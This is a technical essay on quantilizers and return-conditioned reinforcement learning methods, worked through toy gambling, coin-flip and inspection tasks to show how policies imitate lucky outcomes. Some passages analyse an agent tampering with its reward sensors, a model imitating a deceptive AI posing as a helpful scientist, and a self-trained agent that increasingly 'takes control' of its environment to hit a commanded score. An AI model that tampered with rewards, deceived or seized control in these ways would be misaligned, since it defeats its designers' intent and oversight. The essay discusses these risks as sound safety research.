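The definition of a quantilizer doesn't specify how to train one, and one researcher calls this an open problem in a comment on a newsletter from the research organisation Forethought. Adam Jermyn discusses one approach in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, which is to train a generative model on human actions, sample from it several times and keep the best sample. With N samples, no action becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the model, so N plays roughly the role of 1/q.

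The result depends on whether "best" means the highest expected return or the highest actual return. Suppose a designer draws six actions at random from the gambling task. A designer who keeps the action with the highest expected return will choose the safe action 91 per cent of the time, because it only has to be drawn once. A designer who plays all six and keeps the one with the highest actual return will choose the first machine 67 per cent of the time, because a payout of 5 beats every other outcome. As the sample grows, the first method approaches always choosing the safe action, and the second approaches always choosing the first machine.

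Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, suggests in a comment on Jermyn's post that if the data include rewards, it is trivial to build a quantilizer by conditioning the model on a reward in the top 5 per cent of those observed so far. This works in a deterministic environment, where an action's return and its expected return are the same. But in the gambling task, the top 5 per cent of recordings are all wins on the first machine. The resulting agent is a quantilizer over episodes, and it makes the same mistake as any policy with a target of 5.

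*The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* makes a similar point about a search method that samples candidate solutions, scores them and then concentrates on the top-scoring percentage. When scores are noisy, the search optimises a quantile of the score rather than its average.

A language model prompted with a desired outcome can also infer that luck produced it. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) imagine conditioning a model on the observation that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. The model might infer that he moved home to his family if it has little information about him, but if it has the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer an earthquake, since even a very good predictor can't rule one out. A model conditioned on the success of a reckless business plan could likewise infer a lucky break. Jermyn's prompts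 describe the person who acts as "good and extremely capable" instead of describing the result, which gives the model less reason to infer good luck.

Ranking actions by expected return requires good estimates, which are hard to get when disasters are rare. Suppose the inspection task has only 100 recordings, 50 of them without an inspection. The chance that none of those 50 includes an accident is 61 per cent. In that case, skipping the inspection appears to earn 10 every time, while inspecting appears to earn about 9.8. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 that ranks actions by these averages always skips the inspection. A return-conditioned policy with a target of 10 skips it only a little over half the time, so the quantilizer is more dangerous here.

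### Risky actions with good averages

Even with perfect estimates, a quantilizer accepts a gamble that pays well enough on average. If the first machine in the gambling task paid 20 instead of 5, it would average 2.5 and beat the safe action. A quantilizer with q = 1/3 would play it every time and lose 15 half the time. A satisficer that requires an expected return of 1 might play it too. A return-conditioned policy with a target of 1 would never play it, because this machine never pays exactly 1.

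Whether the gamble is a mistake depends on how much the losses matter. If they matter more than their point values reflect, the designer can build that into the utility function. For example, counting each lost point double would lower the machine's average to −5 and make the safe action rank first again. The Forethought comment notes that this kind of risk aversion, in which each extra unit of gain adds less utility, is compatible with maximising expected utility. A quantilizer can use the same utility function.

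Jobst Heitzig and colleagues' *aspiration-based* algorithms handle the spread of returns separately from the expected return. The user specifies an acceptable range for the expected return, and the agent looks for a policy that falls within it instead of one that maximises the expected return. Many policies usually qualify, so the agent can choose among them using safety criteria such as low variance in returns.

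Suppose the user of the original gambling task asks for an expected return of exactly 0. The agent can achieve this by taking the safe action five times out of seven and otherwise playing the second machine, or by taking the safe action five times out of six and otherwise playing the first machine. The returns have variances of 6 and about 22 respectively, so a criterion of low variance favours the mixture with the second machine.

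That is an improvement, but the agent still gambles, because any policy with an expected return of exactly 0 has to gamble some of the time. A range from 0 to 1 solves the problem, because the agent can then minimize variance by always taking the safe action, which has a variance of 0 and returns more than the user's minimum. An exact target can therefore force an agent to gamble even when the target is for the average return.

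Aiming for an expected return also changes how the agent responds to bad luck. In the coin task, the highest achievable expected return is 1.5. To reach it, the agent has to earn 1 on average in the second step, whatever reward the coin gave, so it plays safe even after a bad flip. The return-conditioned policy with a target of 2 instead tries to win back the missing point. The designer could also calculate in advance that no policy has an expected return of 2.

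Variance is an imperfect measure of danger because surprisingly good returns increase it as well as bad ones. Rare disasters do increase it, and in the inspection task it is about 0.36 with an inspection and about 10,000 without. But estimating it correctly again requires having seen the accidents or knowing about them some other way.

### A guarantee relative to γ

The quantilizer's guarantee is only useful if γ is safe. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer causes a disaster at most 100 times as often as γ does. If γ causes one time in a million, the quantilizer causes one at most one time in 10,000. But if γ causes one time in 50, the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. Many datasets in offline reinforcement learning would make a poor γ. For example, half of the Connect Four data came from a player that only stacked pieces in one column.

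Jermyn's main worry is a trade-off between power and safety. A model that imitates a random good person is unlikely to take over the world, but it is also unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. Drawing more samples or using a more demanding prompt makes both outcomes more likely. In rare samples, the model might even imitate a deceptive AI that pretends to be a helpful scientist. Each doubling of selectivity also requires twice as many samples. Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying generative model.

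One reply to Jermyn is that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimisers, not safer than the generative model they sample from. On this view, the bigger problem is that the training distribution may not be safe. Another commenter points out that the guarantee relies on a limit to the hidden cost of an action. Without one, γ's own expected cost could be infinite, which would make the bound of 1/q times that cost infinite too.

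MIRI mentions that a less obvious problem arises when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Sampling from γ may then be acceptable because its large harms and benefits roughly cancel out. The quantilizer's guarantee limits how much the harms can grow, but nothing ensures that the benefits grow with them.

The highest-ranked actions can also be the least trustworthy, since an action may score well by exploiting a flaw in the utility function. A reply to the forum question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* says that removing the top actions can be better if the utility function becomes inaccurate quickly enough there. This resembles the case for a moderate target, except that it removes actions with suspiciously high *expected* utility. In the gambling task, where the utilities are accurate, removing the top third would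 remove the safe action and leave only the two machines.

Tampering with the reward signal is the usual example of such a flaw. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) speculates that a quantilizer may be less likely to tamper with its sensors than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, because tampering probably takes a long and deliberate sequence of actions that γ rarely produces. The quantilizer might observe much less reward but often earn more of the reward its designers intended.

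### When the agent's own episodes join the data

So far γ has been fixed, but it changes in the agent Marks proposes, a Decision Transformer that first learns from human play and then adds its own episodes to its training data. The user can command a fixed reward, which Marks compares to satisficing, or a high percentile of past rewards, which he compares to quantilizing. He expects new, undesirable strategies to spread slowly in this agent, which would give humans time to intervene.

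His argument starts with an agent that remembers 10,000 episodes and aims for the top 5 per cent of rewards. In one episode, the agent discovers a way to cheat by chance and earns far more than in any other. The top 5 per cent consists of this episode and 499 ordinary ones. A policy that always cheated would predict those 499 episodes very badly, so training should make cheating only slightly more common.

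The writer Gwern Branwen disagrees. He argues that a single extreme reward could suddenly change the model's estimate of which rewards are possible, and therefore its behaviour. He also objects that a modest target may not be safe. Ordinary play often scores too high or too low, but an agent with complete control of its environment could stop at exactly the commanded score, so a request for a mediocre score could favour taking control.

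Marks replies that this misdescribes the training. The policy learns to copy the actions taken in past episodes that earned a reward R, rather than to search for the surest way to earn R. The target comes from a stored record of past rewards, not from the model's estimate of what is possible.

The re-weighting formula supports Marks in the short run and Gwern in the long run. Suppose ordinary play earns exactly 100 in 3 per cent of training episodes. In one episode in 10,000, the agent takes control, which always earns exactly 100. For each such episode, about 300 ordinary ones also earn 100, so a policy that fits the data exactly takes control in about 0.3 per cent of its episodes when its target is 100. This is still rare, but about 33 times as often as in the training data.

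If the next policy trains only on these new episodes, the odds of taking control rise by another factor of 33. Over successive rounds, the share of episodes in which the policy takes control goes from 0.3 per cent to 10 per cent, then to 79 and 99 per cent. Conditioning favours whatever hits the target most reliably, so repeating it has much the same result as a search for the surest method, even though the policy never plans to guarantee its score.

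Marks acknowledges that cheating could come to look normal if the agent trained on its own episodes for long enough, and he suggests keeping a fixed share of human episodes in the data, perhaps half. That wouldn't be enough in this example, because human episodes rarely earn exactly 100 and so make up little of the data that match the target. The policy would still end up taking control about 97 per cent of the time.

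A quantilizer has the same weakness if its designer replaces γ with the quantilizer's own recent behaviour. With q = 0.05, an action that starts with a probability of one in 10,000 and stays near the top of the ranking can reach 0.2 per cent after one round, 4 per cent after two and 80 per cent after three. If γ remains the original human distribution, the action's probability never exceeds 0.2 per cent.

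## Which changes stop the copying of luck?

More data doesn't stop return-conditioned policies from copying luck. Paster and colleagues trained one on twenty times as many recorded moves, and it was no better at 2048. A larger dataset gives a more accurate estimate of how often each action preceded a win, but luck still accounts for the same share of the wins.

More data can even make the policy worse if the user always commands the highest return on record, because the policy then always gambles once the data contain a single win. Suppose again that the behaviour policy tries the gamble in 1 per cent of episodes, and that the gamble has a 1 per cent chance of earning 100. A dataset of 1,000 episodes has about a 10 per cent chance of containing a win. The chance rises to 63 per cent with 10,000 episodes, and a win is almost certain with 100,000.

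To get rid of the luck, a designer has to change either the recordings or the quantity that the policy conditions on.

### Retraining on the agent's own episodes

Retraining on new episodes, as the early return-conditioned agents did, can remove a gamble that conditioning on a fixed dataset only retains.

In the gambling task, a policy with a target of 1 plays the second machine a third of the time. Suppose the designer records new episodes from this policy, trains a new policy on only those episodes, and gives it the same target. The second machine pays 1 in half of its plays and the safe action always pays 1, so each round of retraining halves the odds of gambling.

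| Rounds of training | Odds of second machine to safe action | Share of second machine | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1:2 | 33% | −0.17 |
| 2 | 1:4 | 20% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1:8 | 11% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 1:32 | 3% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1:1,024 | 0.1% | 0.997 |

Retraining also fixes the failure in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example, where the behaviour policy rarely takes a reliable action. The average return is 0.5 in the first round and 0.98 in the second.

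But retraining favours the action that hits the target most often, which isn't always the one with the highest average return. In the inspection task, skipping the inspection earns exactly 10 in 99 per cent of runs, compared with 90 per cent for inspecting. With a target of 10, each round of retraining multiplies the odds of skipping by 1.1. The robot skips 52 per cent of inspections after one round, 72 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after fifty. New recordings of accidents don't change this, because their returns never match the target.

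A very high target is even worse, because it makes the gambling hard to undo. With a target of 5, after one round the policy plays the first machine every time, so all its new recordings have returns of 5 or −15. If the user later changes the target to 1, no new recording matches it or includes a safe action. To avoid this, the designer would have to keep some of the old recordings or make the agent occasionally try other actions.

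Retraining doesn't help in the coin task with a target of 2 either. The gamble is still the only way to reach the target after a coin that pays 0, so the policy averages −3.4 after every round of retraining.

### Different commands interfere with each other

The odds of gambling in the table halve because the user always gives the same target. In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) analyse what happens when the agent receives several different commands while it gathers data. An episode then becomes training data for the goal it happened to reach, whatever goal the user had commanded. For a single decision, their update rule amounts to:

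new probability of an action, given a goal ∝ its average probability under all the commands × its hit rate for that goal

Averaging causes the problem when different goals need different actions, because the average policy mixes those actions together and the hit rates have to separate them again. The hit rates do separate them in a deterministic environment, where the wrong action has a hit rate of 0. But in a stochastic environment the wrong action sometimes reaches the goal by luck, so it keeps part of its share of the probability.

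The counterexample has one decision, two actions and two end states. Each action leads to its own end state with probability α and to the other with probability 1 − α. The user commands each end state half the time. The best policy always picks the action that matches the commanded state, so it succeeds with probability α.

Suppose α is 0.6 and the agent starts with this best policy. It takes each action half the time on average, because each goal comes up half the time. After one round of retraining, it picks the matching action only 60 per cent of the time, and its success rate drops from 0.6 to

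0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Further rounds change nothing, since the average policy is still an even mix. In simulations by Štrupl and colleagues with 10,000 episodes per round, the policy also settled after one round and never came close to the best one. They prove more generally that if two goals require different actions for the final step, and every action has some minimum chance of reaching each goal, the retrained policies can't converge to the best policy for both.

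Something similar can happen in the gambling task if the user alternates between targets of 1 and −6, perhaps to test whether the agent responds to them. With a target of −6, the agent always plays the second machine. Half of those plays pay 1, so they enter the next round as examples of how to earn 1. The second machine's share of plays under a target of 1 then rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 3/5 and 2/3, and eventually approaches 100 per cent.

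Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* that this kind of retraining converges to an optimal policy in deterministic environments. They also show that the result is nearly optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic, but for unlimited rounds of retraining they prove this only in special cases, such as when the deterministic version of the task has a single optimal policy. All their results assume finite environments, unlimited data and an exact fit.

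When the environment is further from deterministic, a tiny change in it can make the agent's success rate jump. The policy itself can also jump, as in a simpler, invented case where two actions each hit the target half the time. When they miss, the first earns 0 and the second loses 1,000. If a small change makes the second action hit the target 50.1 per cent of the time, an agent retrained endlessly with that target ends up always taking the second action, which hardly changes its success rate but sharply lowers its average return.

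Štrupl and colleagues obtain a more general result for a version of the method that mixes each new policy with uniformly random actions, much as the Online Decision Transformer encourages varied behaviour. Mixing prevents the lock-in, because no action ever disappears from the data, but it doesn't remove the preference for gambles. When the target is 5 and random actions make up 10 per cent of the mix, the agent in the gambling task would still play the first machine 93 per cent of the time. Their aim is to explain the original method, and they offer no remedy for stochastic environments.

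### ESPER: labels based on groups of episodes

Paster and colleagues' ESPER method keeps the recordings but relabels each episode with the average return of many episodes in which the agent behaved alike. This average can satisfy their condition for hitting a target every time, which the return of a single episode usually fails.

The method has three stages:

1. A network sorts the recorded episodes into groups, which should reflect what the agent did but not how lucky it was.
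2. Another network estimates the average return of each group.
3. The policy trains as usual, except that each step's label is this average and not the return that followed.

The sorting is the difficult part. Paster and colleagues train two networks against each other. One predicts the next state from the history and the group label. The other assigns the groups, and its training minimises

−β_act × log P(action | state, group) + β_adv × log P(next state | history, group)

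The first term rewards groups that help to predict the agent's actions. The second rewards groups that make the next state harder to predict. The predicting network can always learn to ignore a useless label, so the most the sorting network can do to hinder it is leave out all information about chance. The weights β_act and β_adv balance the two terms. Without the first term, the sorting network could put every episode in the same group, and the policy would imitate the data.

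In the gambling task, the ideal groups are the three actions, and their labels are −5, −2.5 and 1. Winning and losing plays of the second machine now share the label −2.5. A policy with a target of 1 always takes the safe action, as the trained version of ESPER learned to do. In the coin task, the ideal groups are the episodes with safe play, which average 1.5, and the episodes with a gamble, which average −8.3. If the command stays at 1.5 throughout the episode, the policy plays safe even after a bad flip. In the inspection task, the labels now reflect the accidents and are 9.8 with an inspection and −0.1 without.

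In a deterministic environment, the next state is fully predictable without the group label, so the second term has no effect. The best grouping then puts each episode in its own group, and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning.

ESPER's performance depends on how well it groups the recordings. It needs a good model of how the environment responds, and it trains two networks against each other, which can be unstable. The same recordings can be grouped in many ways, so results can vary between training runs. Paster and colleagues tuned the weights and the number of groups separately for each task.

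Yang and colleagues object that ESPER doesn't account for random rewards, because its second network predicts only states. They are right about the objective, but the omission may matter less in practice. In the published pseudocode, the sorting network receives states and actions but no rewards, so a random payout that isn't reflected in later states can't influence the groups and averages out within them.

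### Dichotomy of Control: a variable that can't carry luck

Yang and colleagues' method, Dichotomy of Control, replaces the return with a learned variable, z, that summarises the future of the episode. Earlier methods also used such summaries and penalised the total information they contained about the future. Yang and colleagues argue that this penalty fails at any strength, because a strong one removes information about the agent's later actions, so the policy can't learn distinct behaviours, and a weak one leaves in information about luck. They count Villaflor and colleagues' driving method among those with a weak penalty.

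Dichotomy of Control restricts only the information about luck. Write h for everything up to and including the current state, a for the action, r for the reward and s′ for the next state. The method maximises the sum of log π(a | h, z) over all recorded steps, subject to

I(r; z | h, a) = 0 and I(s′; z | h, a) = 0

Here I is *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is zero if knowing z doesn't change the probabilities of the next reward and state once the history and action are known. So z may reveal that the agent will play the second machine, but not whether the machine will pay.

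A network can't enforce these constraints exactly, so the method turns them into a penalty. Another network learns to use z to distinguish the real reward and next state from randomly drawn ones. Training then changes z to make it less useful for this.

To choose z for the policy, the method draws several values from a learned distribution, estimates the average return for each, and picks the one with the highest estimate. If each value of z stands for one action, this is the same as drawing several actions from the data and keeping the one with the highest *expected* return, which is one way to approximate a quantilizer.

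Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's average return equals the estimate for any z that occurs in the data. The proof assumes that the constraints hold exactly, that the networks fit perfectly, and that the recorded rewards and next states have the same probabilities as in the real environment.

The last assumption excludes Ortega and colleagues' two-box example, where the recorded expert knew which box held the prize. Dichotomy of Control and ESPER would both learn that choosing either box always wins the prize. Both methods remove luck that comes after the agent's choice, but they can't correct for hidden information that influenced the choice.

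The guarantee covers every z in the data, so a user could select one with a moderate estimate, but the published procedure always selects the one with the highest. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is poor at combining good parts of different episodes.

### Adding an estimate of expected return

A more common approach keeps the return-conditioned policy and adds a network that estimates the expected return of each action. These estimates average over good and bad luck, so they can be low even for an action that once led to a high return by luck. Whether the policy still responds to a moderate target depends on how it uses the estimates.

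Two methods from 2023 made early use of this idea. Critic-Guided Decision Transformer trains the policy to choose actions whose estimated return matches the target. ACT replaces the target return with an *advantage*, which is an action's expected return minus the behaviour policy's average return in the same state. In the gambling task, the advantages are about −2.8 for the first machine, −0.3 for the second and 3.2 for the safe action. A high command selects the safe action, but a command of about 0 selects the second machine, whose advantage is closest to 0.

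Zheng and colleagues' Value-Guided Decision Transformer (2025) avoids bad gambles by picking the candidate action with the highest estimated value. However, this pulls the policy towards the maximum return even if the user asked for a lower one.

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) measured this effect in QT and QCS, two similar methods that train the policy to increase the estimated value of its actions. On a scale where 100 is expert level, the typical gap between target and result averaged 34.2 points for QT and 32.8 for QCS, against 21.4 for the original Decision Transformer. Both methods score well at high targets, but their policies also tend to pursue high returns when the user asks for a moderate one.

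The paper's own method, Q-ALIGN DT, reduced the average gap to 9.0 points. During training, it compares the actions that the policy chooses for two slightly different targets. It penalises the difference in estimated value only when the higher target leads to the action with the lower value.

This made moderate targets much more meaningful on a simulated running task. The HalfCheetah body ran faster with higher targets and moved more cautiously with lower ones. The researchers then used the target alone to make it run at set speeds, although it had never trained for that. The method scored −142, where 0 would be perfect, compared with −765 for Decision Transformer.

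Those tests used standard benchmarks with little randomness. Getting the order right also doesn't guarantee that returns match their targets. In the gambling task, a policy that takes the safe action for every target satisfies the ordering requirement, since its value never falls as the target rises. The policy still learns what each target means by imitating recordings labelled with their own returns, including lucky ones. If the user asks for 5, the ordering penalty pushes the policy away from the first machine while imitation pushes it back, so the outcome depends on how heavily each is weighted.

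The paper's theory doesn't settle this question. It starts from a bound on the gap between target and average return that shrinks to zero as the data grow. The bound has no term for randomness in the environment, yet in the gambling task with a target of 1, ordinary return conditioning has a gap of 1.17 even with unlimited data. The paper also proves that Q-ALIGN DT approaches always choosing the action with the highest estimated value as the target grows without limit, provided the data cover every action.

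### A provable improvement that makes luck worse

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness of return-conditioned policies, which is that they can't combine the best parts of several episodes. At every step, its method conditions on the highest return-to-go that the data contain from the current state, instead of subtracting past rewards from an initial target. If a poor start leads to a state that an episode with an excellent finish also passed through, the policy can switch to that finish.

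This method provably does at least as well as ordinary return conditioning. The proof applies to deterministic environments because it relies on the action determining the next state. With repeated relabelling of the recordings, the method can find the best policy that the data cover.

In a stochastic environment, however, the highest recorded return is often the luckiest. In the coin task, the highest recorded reward in the second step is 2, which only the gamble can produce. The policy would therefore gamble after both results of the coin and average −8.3. Ordinary conditioning with a target of 2 averages −3.4, and always playing safe averages 1.5. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail in stochastic environments and call this an open problem.

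One version of their method could reduce the damage. Because real data are noisy, it estimates a high *quantile* of the recorded returns instead of the maximum. In the second step of the coin task, 45 per cent of recordings lose 10, 50 per cent earn 1 and 5 per cent earn 2. The 99 per cent quantile is 2, so the policy always gambles. The 90 per cent quantile is 1, so it always plays safe. But in the gambling task, a sixth of the recordings earned 5, so the policy still chooses the first machine with a 90 per cent quantile. The right setting depends on how often the gamble succeeds, which the user may not know.

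The methods differ in how they treat a user who doesn't want the highest possible return.

| Method | What the policy conditions on | Response to a moderate command |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary return conditioning | the return of one episode | copies whatever earned it, including luck |
| ESPER | the average return of a group of episodes | behaves like a group with that average |
| Dichotomy of Control | a variable without information about luck | possible in principle, but the published procedure picks the highest estimate |
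| Critic-Guided Decision Transformer | a return, with training towards actions of matching value | aims for actions with a moderate expected return |
| ACT | an action's advantage | a command near 0 selects actions of average quality |
| Value-Guided Decision Transformer | a return, with a choice between candidates by estimated value | the choice between candidates favours the maximum |
| Q-ALIGN DT | a return, with higher targets linked to higher values | aims lower than at a high target, but may miss the exact amount |
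| Liu and colleagues' method | the highest recorded return from the current state | none, since the user sets no target |

### Obeying a bad command

A policy that conditions on expected returns follows commands more faithfully, including low ones. An ESPER policy in the gambling task plays the first machine if the user commands −5, and in Connect Four the trained policy could lose as reliably as it won. If the user commands an average return of −0.1, the inspection robot skips every inspection. A moderate command is therefore safe only if the behaviour that produces that average is safe.

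An average return may not distinguish safe behaviour from gambling. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain return of 0 and a fair bet that wins or loses 10. Both have an expected return of 0, so ESPER gives them the same label, and a policy with a target of 0 reproduces whatever mixture the data contained. If the behaviour policy bet 70 per cent of the time, the new policy does too. Yang and colleagues object to conditioning on average returns because one label can cover such different behaviours.

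Ordinary return conditioning with a target of 0 always makes the right choice in this example. It takes the certain return because the bet never yields exactly 0. ESPER averages the outcomes, which removes the only information that distinguished the two options.

Dichotomy of Control can give the two behaviours different values of z, so the policy doesn't have to mix them. But the estimated return is 0 for both, so the procedure doesn't favour the certain one. Neither does a method that maximises expected return. If winning the bet gave a return of 10.2 instead of 10, the bet's average return would be 0.1, and an exact maximiser would always bet.

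### What a separate limit on risk would add

A designer could make the distinction explicit by adding a second label for risk. The groups in ESPER are a natural starting point because each should contain good and bad luck in realistic proportions. The designer could calculate the average and spread of the returns in each group, then command an average of 0 with a low spread. A single episode's return can't provide this label because one number has no spread. A limit on risk can therefore work only if episodes are grouped without regard to luck.

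The choice of measure also matters. All four options below have an expected return of 0.

| Option | Variance | Chance of losing more than 5 | Average of the worst 1% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Win or lose 10 with equal probability | 100 | 50% | −10 |
| Win 1 in 99% of cases, lose 99 in 1% | 99 | 1% | −99 |
| Lose 1 in 99% of cases, win 99 in 1% | 99 | 0% | −1 |

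A limit on variance treats the last three options almost identically, although their largest losses are 10, 99 and 1. A rule that allows at most a 5 per cent chance of losing more than 5 rejects the fair bet but accepts the option that can lose 99. A limit on *conditional value at risk*, the average of the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, separates the options by how bad their worst cases are.

Any such limit has to allow for luck the agent can't avoid. In the coin task, even the policy that always plays safe has a variance of 0.25, all of it from the coin, so a limit below 0.25 would rule out every policy.

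Measures that focus on rare losses also need the most data, as with the accidents in the inspection task. With 100 recordings of the option that has a 1 per cent chance of losing 99, there is a 37 per cent chance that none contains the loss. If none does, the group would pass every limit in the table and look better than the option that always returns 0.
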